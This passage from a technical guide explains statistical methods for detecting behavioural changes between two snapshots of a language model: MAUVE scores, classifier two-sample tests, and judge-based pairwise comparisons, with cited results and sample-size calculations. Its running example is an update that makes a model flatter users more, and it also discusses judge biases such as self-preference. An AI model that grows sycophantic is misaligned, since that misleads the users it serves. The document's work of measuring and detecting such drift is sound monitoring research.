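The result on reviews is mildly encouraging for detecting a change of tone, since praise and complaint are close to what tone means here. But those reviews are strongly positive or negative throughout, while the flattery in the invented example takes up a single sentence. The results are less encouraging for style. Authorship is the probe closest to style, and general clusters hardly captured it. A snapshot that began to write in clipped notes would drop articles and other stopwords. Dropping articles seems not to affect the MAUVE score, but dropping other stopwords does. The replies would also be shorter, so a drop in the score could reflect length more than style. None of the probes concerned values.

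In a snapshot comparison, k‑means clusters the replies. If the prompts range over many topics, it will tend to divide the replies by topic, as it could with the discussion groups. One remedy is to subtract each prompt's average embedding before clustering, as with the Fréchet distance.

All of these findings come from English text and encoders of the GPT‑2 and BERT generation. Larger versions of GPT‑2 captured more of every property that Pimentel and colleagues tested, so a current encoder might do better on tone and style, but one would need to rerun the probes with the intended encoder to confirm this.

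### The last words count most

The default embedding adds another bias because last-token states respond weakly to the start of a text. Kornhardt and colleagues measured this with a sliced Wasserstein distance on GPT‑2 Large states. The distance between two sets of real texts of at most 256 tokens was 0.97. Replacing ten tokens in each text of one set raised it to 2.55 when the replaced tokens were at the beginning, 3.75 in the middle and 23.92 at the end.

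The bias can change a comparison between models. Kornhardt and colleagues scored two sizes of a text generator called ELF against real web pages, and the scores differed by 0.168. When they removed the last eight tokens from every text, real and generated, the difference shrank to 0.024, while the score between two sets of real pages hardly moved. Most of the apparent gap between the two models had therefore come from how their texts ended. The cut reduced the share of the larger model's texts ending in a full stop from 54% to under 3%.

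In another case they weighted the texts, without changing them, so that the last tokens of the generated texts were as varied as those of real pages. One generator's score rose from 0.49 to 0.59, so the last token explained only part of its low score.

Chat replies often have formulaic endings. If an update made a model add a closing question such as "Would you like a recipe?", MAUVE could fall sharply, while adding a compliment at the start might not change the score. A token limit that cuts off more replies from one snapshot than from the other could also lower the score. A simple check is to delete the last sentence of every reply and compute the score again.

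Mean pooling spreads the weight more evenly, but the score then runs out of range quickly. Kornhardt and colleagues corrupted one of two sets of real web texts, either by inserting a meaningless marker between words or by shuffling some of the words:

| Share of words affected | Marker, last token | Marker, mean pooling | Shuffling, last token | Shuffling, mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.970 | 0.973 |
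| 1% | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| 5% | 0.789 | 0.471 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| 10% | 0.656 | 0.062 | 0.842 | 0.824 |
| 20% | 0.456 | 0.018 | 0.356 | 0.121 |

With mean pooling, a text with a marker at every tenth word scores almost as badly as one with a marker at every word (0.012). The upper rows matter more for comparing snapshots. Shuffling one word in a hundred changes nearly every long text, but it moved both scores by no more than about 0.002.

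### Replies, clusters and chance

The first row of that table also shows that two sets of real web pages scored 0.97 rather than 1, even though nothing had changed between them. The gap is due to chance, because two samples of N replies from the same snapshot, grouped into k clusters, differ by a KL divergence of roughly (k − 1)/N. For 5,000 replies and 500 clusters, that is 0.1, which lowers the score to about 0.97. With 25,000 replies and the same 500 clusters, an unchanged snapshot would score about 0.998.

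So an unchanged snapshot with 5,000 replies scores lower than the 0.987 that the flattery example reaches with unlimited replies. Scores are comparable only when they are computed from the same number of replies and clusters. If each of the 500 clusters held only flattering or only neutral replies, the changed pair would score about 0.92 with 5,000 replies a side, clearly below 0.97. With one cluster for every ten replies, a test based on such ideal clusters would need roughly 600 replies a side for 80% power, while a direct count of flattering replies would need 110.

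Kornhardt and colleagues varied both numbers, using up to 25,000 texts a side. When they compared two sets of real sentences with a fixed number of clusters, the score rose towards 1 as the samples grew, as the estimate above predicts. When they compared a model's output with real sentences and used one cluster for every ten texts, a common choice, the score fell as the samples grew and had not settled at 5,000. The decomposition suggests that the score fell because the clusters became finer as their number grew, which moved some of the difference from within clusters to between them, where MAUVE can measure it.

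Pillutla and colleagues called MAUVE robust, and their evidence is sound for ranking systems. They ranked combinations of model size and sampling method by MAUVE score, then changed how the score was computed and ranked them again. With anything from 100 to 5,000 clusters, the rank correlation with the default of 500 was at least 0.99. Two other ways of dividing up the embeddings also gave at least 0.99, and replacing GPT‑2 Large with RoBERTa as the encoder gave 0.993. They noted that the scores themselves could change.

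Both findings can be true, since every score can change while the ranking stays the same. An analyst with one pair of snapshots has a single score and nothing to rank. The rankings were also fairly easy to preserve because the text ranged from near-human to very repetitive, so their stability doesn't show that MAUVE would put three similar snapshots in the same order under every setting.

In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) also tested other divergences and ways of estimating them, and again found agreement with human judgments. One estimation method trains a classifier to estimate the ratio of the two probabilities, and another fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of embeddings. According to Pillutla's poster on that work, all the methods worked in practice, but the Gaussian one was sensitive to its settings.

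Smoothing addresses the narrower problem of clusters that hold no replies from one snapshot. The histogram puts the probability of that snapshot's replies there at zero, although a larger sample might well contain some. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (Liu, Pillutla and colleagues, 2021) shows that smoothed estimates can overcome this. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate, for instance, adds half a reply to every count, and the name MAUVE* usually refers to a score computed from histograms smoothed in this way. The gain for snapshots is probably modest. With 5,000 replies and 500 equally full clusters, this smoothing would raise an unchanged snapshot's score only from about 0.966 to 0.971, and it shrinks real differences in the same proportion.

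### Settings to fix and report

The public software for MAUVE needs only two lists of texts and returns a number, as Pillutla's overview page demonstrates, so it is easy to publish a score without its settings. Nobody can interpret or reproduce it without the following:

- the encoder, how it turns a reply into one vector, and whether the vector also covers the prompt;
- the length at which long replies are cut, and how many replies from each snapshot reach it;
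- the number of prompts and the number of replies to each;
- the number of clusters, any reduction of the embeddings beforehand (Pimentel and colleagues kept 90% of the variance), and the random seeds;
- the scaling constant and any smoothing.

The seeds matter because k‑means starts from random positions and can end with different clusters. For the two shortened ELF samples, the scores had standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.017 over three clustering runs. This variation is as large as the effect of flattery in the ideal case above, so the analyst should average several runs.

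The same-snapshot control should appear next to the score. The estimate of 0.97 can't replace it, because when both samples answer the same prompts and the clusters partly follow topic, the histograms differ less by chance and an unchanged snapshot scores higher.

A permutation test takes little compute here because the clustering ignores which snapshot wrote which reply. The analyst can shuffle the snapshot labels within each prompt and recount without embedding or clustering again. Before reading a high score as good news, the analyst should also deliberately introduce a rise in flattery large enough to cause concern and check that the score falls below the control's range.

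## Training a classifier to tell the snapshots apart

A classifier learns from examples which features separate the two snapshots. MMD and MAUVE instead rely on a kernel or encoder to determine which features to compare, and these may not be the features that changed. If the classifier can tell which snapshot produced replies that weren't in its training data, the snapshots differ.

### The procedure

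Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the general test and work out its power. For two snapshots, it runs as follows:

1. Put the same prompts to both snapshots, collect equally many replies from each, and label every reply "older" or "newer".
2. Divide the prompts at random into a training set and a test set. All replies to a prompt go to the same side, as do replies to its paraphrases.
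3. Train a classifier on the training replies. Any choice between classifiers or settings must also rely on these replies alone.
4. Let the classifier label the test replies.
5. Compare the share of correct labels with the 50% expected from guessing.

The classifier can be as simple as logistic regression, which assigns a weight to each feature of a reply, such as the presence of a word, then adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability that the reply is from the newer snapshot. A fine-tuned encoder is a more powerful classifier.

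The split by prompt in step 2 is easy to get wrong. Suppose each snapshot answers each prompt once, and a random split puts the older reply about bread in the training set and the newer one in the test set. A classifier that has learned to associate bread with the older snapshot will then mislabel the newer reply. Accuracy can fall below 50% for identical snapshots, and the same effect can hide a real change. Accuracy can also be too high if the snapshots gave unequal numbers of replies to a prompt. If most replies about bread came from the older snapshot, recognising the topic is enough to beat chance.

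Even with equal numbers of replies from each snapshot, a classifier that saw the prompt in training may have learned that the newer snapshot blames the yeast for this particular loaf. That difference is real, but it is weak evidence of how the snapshots differ on other prompts.

### What accuracy says about distance

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the older replies that the classifier labels correctly and the newer replies that it labels correctly. Let A be the set of all texts that it would label "newer". It is right about an older reply with probability 1 − P(A) and about a newer one with probability Q(A), so

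$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\big[1-P(A)\big]+\tfrac12\,Q(A)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[Q(A)-P(A)\big]$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest possible value of Q(A) − P(A), so the best possible balanced accuracy is **½ + TV/2**. A classifier reaches this accuracy by labelling each reply with the snapshot more likely to produce it.

In the flattery example, the best rule is to label flattering replies "newer" and neutral ones "older". It correctly labels 95% of the older replies and 15% of the newer ones, for an average accuracy of 55%. More training data or a larger classifier can't raise that average, because most replies contain almost no evidence of which snapshot produced them.

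Doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives Q(A) − P(A) for the set this classifier learned. Another set may have a larger gap, so the result is a lower estimate of TV. In the flattery example, an accuracy of 53% would give 0.06, although the true TV is 0.10. Chance can push the measured accuracy above its true value, so a cautious analyst does this calculation with the lower end of the accuracy's confidence interval.

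A classifier that sees only replies can't be more accurate than the pooled TV allows. In the earlier example, where flattery rises by ten points on half of the prompts and falls by ten on the rest, a compliment is evidence for the newer snapshot on some prompts and for the older one on others. To use that evidence, the classifier has to infer the prompt from the reply or receive it as an extra input. With the prompt, its best accuracy is again 55%.

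### The number of test replies

If the classifier were guessing, the number of correct labels would follow a binomial distribution, like heads in a series of coin tosses. Let ε be the margin by which the true accuracy exceeds 50%. Solving Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula for the total number of test replies gives

$$n=\frac{\big(\tfrac12 z_\alpha+z_\beta\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}\big)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

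In the flattery example, ε is 0.05, so a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about 620 test replies, or 310 from each snapshot. That is nearly three times the 110 per snapshot that a direct count of flattery needs, even though the ideal classifier looks only for flattery.

The extra replies compensate for noise that the analyst can remove. The binomial calculation treats each reply's source snapshot as a coin toss, so the test set might contain more older replies than newer ones. The ideal classifier labels about 90% of replies "older", so a surplus of older replies raises its accuracy without making it any better at telling the snapshots apart. The analyst can prevent this by using exactly m replies from each snapshot. The number of replies classified correctly is then m plus the number of flattering newer replies minus the number of flattering older ones, which is equivalent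 to the direct count and needs 110 replies from each snapshot.

The analyst must also change the threshold to get this benefit. With 110 replies from each snapshot and the binomial threshold, the test would give false alarms well under 1% of the time but would detect the rise in flattery less than 40% of the time. Shuffling the snapshot labels within each prompt gives the right threshold, because it keeps the number of replies labeled with each snapshot equal.

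Another improvement is to test the classifier's scores instead of its accuracy. A score is the classifier's estimated probability that a reply is from the newer snapshot. In the example, the ideal scores are 0.75 for a flattering reply and 0.47 for a neutral one. Accuracy counts each as one guess, although the evidence for the first is much stronger. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that counts of right and wrong labels can have high variance and that their reasoning extends to graded scores. The analyst can compare the average score of the newer replies with that of the older ones, again testing the difference by shuffling labels. With the ideal scores, this also takes 110 replies from each snapshot.

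Scores help most when the classifier is badly calibrated. If it gave flattering replies 0.49 and neutral ones 0.45, it would label every reply "older", and its balanced accuracy would be 50%. An analyst could still detect the change from its average scores as well as from the ideal ones. These sample sizes assume that the analyst tests only once, after the test set is complete. An analyst who checks repeatedly as replies arrive needs a sequential test.

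### The cost of training

The test set usually needs fewer replies than the training set. Suppose the analyst trains on 110 replies from each snapshot, and 1,000 ordinary words each appear in a tenth of all replies. By chance alone, nearly 20 of these words will differ between the snapshots by ten percentage points or more, which is as large as the true difference in flattery. Nothing in the training replies distinguishes these chance differences from real ones. With 1,000 training replies from each snapshot, a chance difference of that size would almost never occur. Adding 110 test replies brings the total to about ten times what the direct count needs, because the classifier has to learn from the replies that flattery changed.

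A classifier that has learned only part of the difference also needs a larger test set. If it reaches 52.5% accuracy instead of 55%, the binomial test needs about 2,470 replies instead of 620. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible classifier can find more complicated differences than a simple one, but it needs more replies for training, which leaves fewer for testing.

Cross-validation makes better use of the replies by testing on all of them. The analyst divides the prompts into, say, five groups, trains a classifier on four, tests it on the fifth, and rotates until each group has been the test set once. Because the five classifiers share training data, their errors aren't independent and the binomial formula no longer holds exactly. A valid permutation test shuffles the labels within each prompt and retrains all five classifiers for every shuffle. This takes little compute for logistic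 regression on stored embeddings but is rarely practical for a fine-tuned encoder.

### Which models classifiers can tell apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind, using models from 2024 (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025). For each model, they used 10,000 replies for training and 1,000 for testing. They fine-tuned LLM2vec, an encoder made from a language model, on the first 512 tokens of each reply.

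| Replies to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok‑2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek‑V3 | 97.1% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before and after instruction training | 96.8% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 72B | 85.5% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | 63.1% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with greedy decoding and with ordinary sampling | 59.6% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary sampling and with top‑k sampling | 50.0% | 50% |

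Top‑k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. The two Qwen rows that compare sizes give the highest and lowest accuracies among the six possible pairs of sizes, and 59.6% was the highest accuracy for any pair of decoding methods. Sun and colleagues used greedy decoding for the instruction-trained models of each size, so the Qwen figures may not hold for sampled replies.

They call the results for decoding methods only marginally better than chance, which fairly describes how well the classifier can identify a single reply. But if the test set again had 1,000 replies a side, 59.6% accuracy would be overwhelming evidence that the distributions differ, because random guessing would rarely score above 52%.

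Newer models don't seem much harder to tell apart. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a classifier reached 97.4% among five models that included GPT‑5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Its task was easier, though, because each text it judged was a whole round of conversation between agents.

None of these comparisons involves two successive releases of one model, but Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) include three that do in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They sampled one reply from each model to each of 799 prompts at temperature 1 and used logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation, keeping all replies to a prompt in the same fold. The features in the second column below are counts of length, layout, punctuation and repetition. The third adds grammar, words, short character strings and an embedding.

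| Successive releases | Length, layout, punctuation, repetition | All features | Embeddings centred on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and its 0731 version | 58.1% | 66.7% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 60.3% | 66.4% | 73.3% |
| Mistral Small 2501 and Mistral Small 3.2 | 74.3% | 94.4% | 98.8% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 63.8% for the Llama pair with all features.) By the formula above, 66.7% implies a TV of at least 0.33 between the two DeepSeek releases, or about 0.29 after allowing for sampling error. The Mistral update changed replies so much that the classifier could match nearly all of them to the right snapshot. Three pairs are too few to show how much replies typically change between snapshots. Modarres and colleagues caution that replies from a commercial service may reflect the serving software as well as the model's weights.

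For the last column, Modarres and colleagues subtracted each prompt's average embedding, the adjustment suggested earlier for the Fréchet distance. They treat this as a diagnostic because someone with a single text of unknown origin couldn't do it. An analyst comparing snapshots always can, but centring makes the task easier because the classifier in effect receives both replies and has to pick the newer one. An accuracy of 72.7% on that task guarantees an average per-prompt TV of only 0.23, which is the margin over 50% rather than twice that margin. The two centred embeddings are also mirror images, so each prompt provides one independent decision instead of two.

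Modarres and colleagues also tested changes of known strength. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with LoRA, then applied between 5% and 100% of the learned change to the weights. Averaged over all strengths, classifiers using each group of features distinguished the adapted model from the original with 58% to 60% accuracy for Llama and 68% to 70% for Qwen. Between neighbouring strengths, accuracy was only 51% to 53% for Llama and 55% to 57% for Qwen. A classifier may therefore miss each of several small updates even if it could detect their combined effect.

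A classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the prompts. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier to tell eight models from different families apart and tested it on prompts from another source. It was right 95% of the time on requests for arguments or advice but only 36% of the time when the models had to rewrite a given passage, with chance at 12.5%. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) applied Sun and colleagues' method to scientific abstracts that four models had polished, and accuracy was about 60%. Rewriting and polishing leave a model few choices, so a test made up of such tasks may miss an update that changes how the model gives advice. Single exchanges may also reveal less than longer conversations. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), accuracy at naming the model rose from 59% on second-turn answers to 85% on fourth-turn answers.

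An analyst should train a new classifier for every pair of snapshots, because one trained on an earlier pair may not suit the next. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained Sun and colleagues' classifier to recognise five model families from an early version of each. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99.6% on those versions to 72.0% on later ones. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) found that such failures can be sudden. It trained detectors to separate human-written abstracts from rewrites by a vendor's earlier models. For 18 of 20 new versions, the detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites, but they caught only 27% for GPT‑5 and 4% for Meta's Muse Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary had moved furthest from that of their predecessors.

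### Finding out what the classifier uses

An analyst can test which features separate the snapshots by altering all the replies in the same way, training a new classifier on the altered replies, and comparing its accuracy with the original classifier's. Sun and colleagues did this for the five chat models and for four small open models trained to follow instructions.

| What the classifier receives | Five chat models | Four small open models |
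|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Replies to prompts that ask for at most 100 words | not tested | 93.0% |
| Replies to prompts that ask for plain text | not tested | 91.4% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% | 77.7% |
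| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Chinese translations by another model | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

Formatting alone gave the classifier 73.1% accuracy among the chat models, yet removing formatting and punctuation lowered accuracy by only about two points. The replies' other features carry much of the same evidence, so the classifier can still tell the models apart without formatting. A small drop therefore doesn't show that the snapshots are alike in the removed feature. Each feature is worth testing twice, once by removing it and once by keeping nothing else.

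The result for shuffled words shows how much of the difference lies in vocabulary. Logistic regression on single words and word pairs reached 85.5% for the chat models, and its largest weights identify the words responsible. GPT‑4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". A linear classifier can also use judge-scored traits instead of words. Reading the test replies that the classifier labels correctly with the most confidence can also show what changed.

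Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning plays a larger part than exact wording. This is less certain, because a paraphrase preserves more than meaning. Modarres and colleagues told their paraphrasing model to keep the tone, the lists and roughly the length, so any difference in those would remain. In their comparison of eight model families, accuracy fell from 81% to 72% with paraphrasing, and to 56% when they also removed capitals, punctuation, formatting and 15 words from each end. Summaries remove more of the style, so the 58% accuracy that Sun and colleagues found with summaries is better evidence that the models differ in what they include.

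Successive releases are harder to tell apart, and altering their replies makes it harder still. For Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B, Modarres and colleagues got 63.8% accuracy with all features on the original replies, 60.0% on paraphrases, and 55.4% on paraphrases that they had also trimmed and stripped. With centred embeddings, cutting 15 words from each end of long replies lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 62.6%. Much of the difference that the embeddings captured was therefore in the first and last words.

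The same set of alterations would locate the flattery in the invented example:

- Stripping the formatting would leave the best accuracy at 55%.
- Shuffling the words would probably leave it close to 55%, because the words of the compliment would still be there.
- Deleting the first sentence would lower it to exactly 50%.
- Summarising would probably also bring it close to 50%, since few summaries would keep a compliment.

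Together, these results would point to something in the wording of the opening that has little to do with the content.

Asking the models for short or plain replies is a different kind of control from editing their replies, because it changes the prompts. It shows how the snapshots differ when they follow that instruction, and an update may have changed how well they follow it. To check whether length explains an existing difference, an analyst can instead compare replies of similar length or cut all replies to the same number of words.

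### When accuracy misleads

If one easy cue separates the snapshots, a classifier may learn little else. Sun and colleagues' classifiers were right about half the time after reading only the first token of a reply. Suppose an update replaces "Certainly" with "Of course" at the start of every reply and also makes the model more willing to approve of dishonesty. The first word is enough for 100% accuracy, so training would do little to make the classifier learn the second change, and neither its accuracy nor its weights would reveal it. The remedy is to delete the opening words, retrain, and keep removing whatever the classifier relies on until accuracy approaches 50%.

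Errors in collecting the replies, such as a blank line that one script adds, can also let the classifier reach near-perfect accuracy even when the weights are identical. A control that collects replies from one snapshot by both methods will expose these errors.

Accuracy also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. All ten pairs of chat models in Sun and colleagues' study scored between 97.2% and 99.9%, so it is hard to tell from the scores which models are most alike. A classifier could score 100% whether an update changed one word at the start of every reply or replaced the entire model. Accuracy approaches 100% sooner with long replies because small differences add up. When Modarres and colleagues gave their classifier 50 words of a paraphrased and stripped reply, it picked the right model out of eight 22% to 27% of the time, depending on where the words came from. With the full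 reply, it was right about half the time.

Large changes can all push the classifier's accuracy close to 100%, so an analyst who wants to rank them can give the classifier short excerpts of equal length. Excerpts from the middle of replies, however, will miss any change in the openings. The analyst can also use the classifier's scores to estimate the KL divergence D(Q‖P), which has no upper limit. If f is a well-calibrated probability that a reply came from the newer snapshot, ln(f/(1 − f)) estimates the log-ratio between the two snapshots' probabilities for that reply, and the average over the newer replies estimates D(Q‖P). But distinguishing a score of 0.999 from one of 0.99999 takes far more test replies than most studies have, so this estimate is least reliable for large changes.

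An accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret than a high one. It may mean that the snapshots hardly differ, or that the classifier was too weak or had too few examples. On text from four base models (models without instruction training), Sun and colleagues got 66.0% accuracy with BERT, an older encoder, and 87.3% with LLM2vec. For the two DeepSeek releases, Modarres and colleagues got 60.5% from ordinary embeddings and 68.3% from words and character strings. An analyst who tried only the weaker option would have underestimated the difference, and might have found none after a smaller update.

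Accuracy gives only a lower estimate of TV, so a result near 50% can't prove that TV is small. But if the same kind of classifier, trained on the same number of texts, usually detects a planted ten-point rise in flattery, a null result on the real pair is good evidence against a rise of that size on those prompts. It is much weaker evidence against a change in values, which may be harder for the classifier to learn.

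## Judging pairs of replies on named traits

An analyst who already suspects that a particular trait has changed can measure it directly, without training a classifier. They can count occurrences of the trait with a short program or ask a judge (a person or a language model) which of two replies has more of it.

### Traits that software can count

A few lines of code can measure length and count headings, tables and exclamation marks, with the same result every time. Programs with dictionaries can also count kinds of words. LIWC, a program from psychology, sorts words into categories using a dictionary of 6,400 entries. VADER adds up word weights to give a text a sentiment score between −1 and 1.

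Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, tested whether such counts reveal that a provider has replaced a model. They had five older OpenAI models write 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets each, and compared the models with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For a count such as words per text, this test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_t\,|F_P(t)-F_Q(t)|$$

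Here F_P(t) is the share of the older model's texts with a word count of at most t. Because "at most t words" describes a set of texts, D can't exceed the TV between the full distributions. D also responds to changes that don't affect the average, such as when half of the replies get longer and half get shorter.

Perplexity did not differ significantly between two halves of the same model's output for any of the five models. D was 0.365 between text-davinci-003 and its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so the TV was at least about 0.35.

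Dima and colleagues then mixed texts from these two models and compared samples whose shares of newer text differed by a few percentage points, as could happen if an update arrived in the middle of a test. Word count detected a difference of 3 points 97% of the time with 11,000 texts in each sample, and a difference of 2 points 84% of the time with 22,000. Sentiment did as well only with a difference of 3 points and 22,000 texts. LIWC's score for analytical language missed nearly every difference, even those of 10 points. Word count probably did best because the newer model's texts were about 2.7 times as long, which won't be true of every update.

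These detection rates may not hold for fresh samples. At a difference of 1 point, the test flagged no feature, although a 5% test should flag a given feature about one time in twenty even when nothing has changed. The most likely explanation is that the two samples in each pair shared most of their texts, which would remove the chance variation that a real comparison has.

A count can also measure something other than the intended trait. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with an ordinary system prompt, then added a line that began "Ignore the following" and called the model either the saddest or the happiest ever. The average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad line and to 0.48 with the happy one. The test detected both changes but didn't show their direction. The sample reviews in the paper all praise gothic novels, and a sentiment dictionary may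 well count "haunting" and "dark secrets" as negative even when the reviewer loved the book.

Reply length would be a poor measure for the flattery example. If a flattering opening is ten words longer than a neutral one, the rise from 5% to 15% adds one word to the average reply. When reply lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, detecting that increase takes about 124,000 replies from each snapshot. Searching for "great question" would work better, but it would miss flattery that the newer snapshot worded differently.

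### The judging procedure

A judge can recognise flattery in any wording. For two snapshots, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take one reply from each snapshot to the same prompt.
2. Remove anything that identifies the snapshots, and label the replies A and B at random.
3. Ask about one trait, for example "Which reply flatters the user more: A, B or neither?"
4. Ask again with the replies in the opposite order. Record a win only if both answers pick the same reply, and otherwise a tie.
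5. Have people judge a sample of the same pairs, and check how often the judge agrees with them.

Hiding the source matters for model judges as well as for people. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a reply as the judge's own, or as another model's, biases the verdict. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies the fourth step by judging every pair in both orders and recording a win only when the two verdicts match.

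In the flattery example, only the newer reply flatters in 0.15 × 0.95 = 14.25% of pairs, and only the older one in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. The other 81.5% are ties. With W wins for the newer snapshot and L for the older, the analyst concludes that flattery has risen if

$$\frac{W-L}{\sqrt{W+L}}>1.645$$

The test is one-sided at the 5% level and excludes ties. If the judge makes no mistakes, about 105 pairs give 80% power, which is roughly as many replies as a direct count needs. Testing ten traits at 0.5% each keeps the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%, but requires about 200 pairs.

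The difference between wins and losses, 14.25 − 4.25, is the ten-point rise in flattery. Other ways of reporting the same result can mislead. The newer snapshot wins 77% of the pairs that aren't ties, but a rise in flattery from just 0.05% to 0.15% would give 75%. If each tie counts as half a win, the newer snapshot scores 55%, the same as the best classifier's accuracy. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately is safest.

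### "Which is better?" is a different question

In many evaluations, the judge picks the better reply. This measures approval, as OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT‑4o did, and approval may depend very little on the trait that changed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured this dependence in three public collections of human choices between replies. An automated grader scored each reply from 0 to 6 on how far it validated the user's claims. The table compares the replies people preferred with the ones they rejected.

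| Collection | Preferred reply more validating | Equal | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH‑RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People only slightly preferred validating replies, and the strength of that preference depended on who was choosing and what the user had said. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap between "more" and "less" validation was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on replies, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Chatbot Arena voters could therefore judge a more validating snapshot to be an improvement while Community Alignment annotators judge it to be slightly worse.

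Suppose that in the flattery example judges call the flattering reply better in 60% of the pairs where only one reply flatters. Their answers then contain much less information about the change:

| Question | Newer wins | Older wins | Ties | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flattering, ties allowed | 14.25% | 4.25% | 81.5% | 105 |
| More flattering, ties forbidden | 55% | 45% | 0 | 610 |
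| Better, ties allowed | 10.25% | 8.25% | 81.5% | 2,850 |
| Better, ties forbidden | 51% | 49% | 0 | 15,500 |

Forbidding ties makes the judge guess whenever the replies are equal, and the guesses bury the real differences in noise.

A 50% win rate is compatible with any amount of change. If an update added a compliment to every reply, and half of the judges liked compliments while the other half disliked them, each snapshot would win half the time even though the TV would be 1. If none of the judges cared, they would call every pair a tie. A win rate on the named trait avoids this problem, but it isn't a distance either. If every newer reply were slightly warmer than every older one, the newer snapshot would win every pair, just as it would if its replies were much warmer. Asking the judge to rate the difference as slight or large helps distinguish these cases.

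A question about a related trait is also a poor substitute. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a model judge score 8,830 replies from eight Gemini models to prompts designed to invite sycophancy. The judge's assessments of whether the models had complied with the request explained only 29% of the variance in its sycophancy scores. The word "sycophantic" is itself too broad. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates exaggerated praise of the user from agreement with a claim that the model would otherwise reject. A judge asked which reply is more sycophantic may apply either meaning, so the question should name one and give an example.

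### How judges go wrong

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured bias by having five models judge pairs of replies that an unbiased judge should call a tie. Some pairs were identical, some differed only in length, and some had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the markup for headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted reply minus the share for the other.

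| Judge | Favours longer replies | Favours Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT‑4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting might make replies easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT‑4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. An update that adds headings would therefore win many comparisons just because of the headings.

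Bias towards the first position was at most 0.04 for all five judges. But that test used identical replies, which are easy to call a tie, and Soumik cites another benchmark from 2026 on which eight of nine judges tended to keep answering "A". Judging each pair in both orders is therefore still worthwhile. All of these scores come from judges released by 2025, with about 50 pairs per bias and questions about overall quality. A question about flattery might produce smaller or different biases.

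Self-preference is the tendency of a model judge to favour its own replies. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that it may be part of a wider preference for text the judge finds probable. Self-preference is hard to measure because the judge's own replies may in fact be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes this problem and cites studies in which judges also favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them.

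*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* used GPT‑5.1 to judge answers that GPT‑5.1 had written in different configurations, so a preference for its own text could not favour either side. It could if one of the two snapshots were the judge, since that snapshot will usually assign higher probability to its own replies. A third model, preferably from another developer, is a better choice. The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Keough's judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, rated replies from its own generation as slightly more sycophantic than the others, by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, after adjusting for the type of prompt and the instructions.

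### What the corrections achieve

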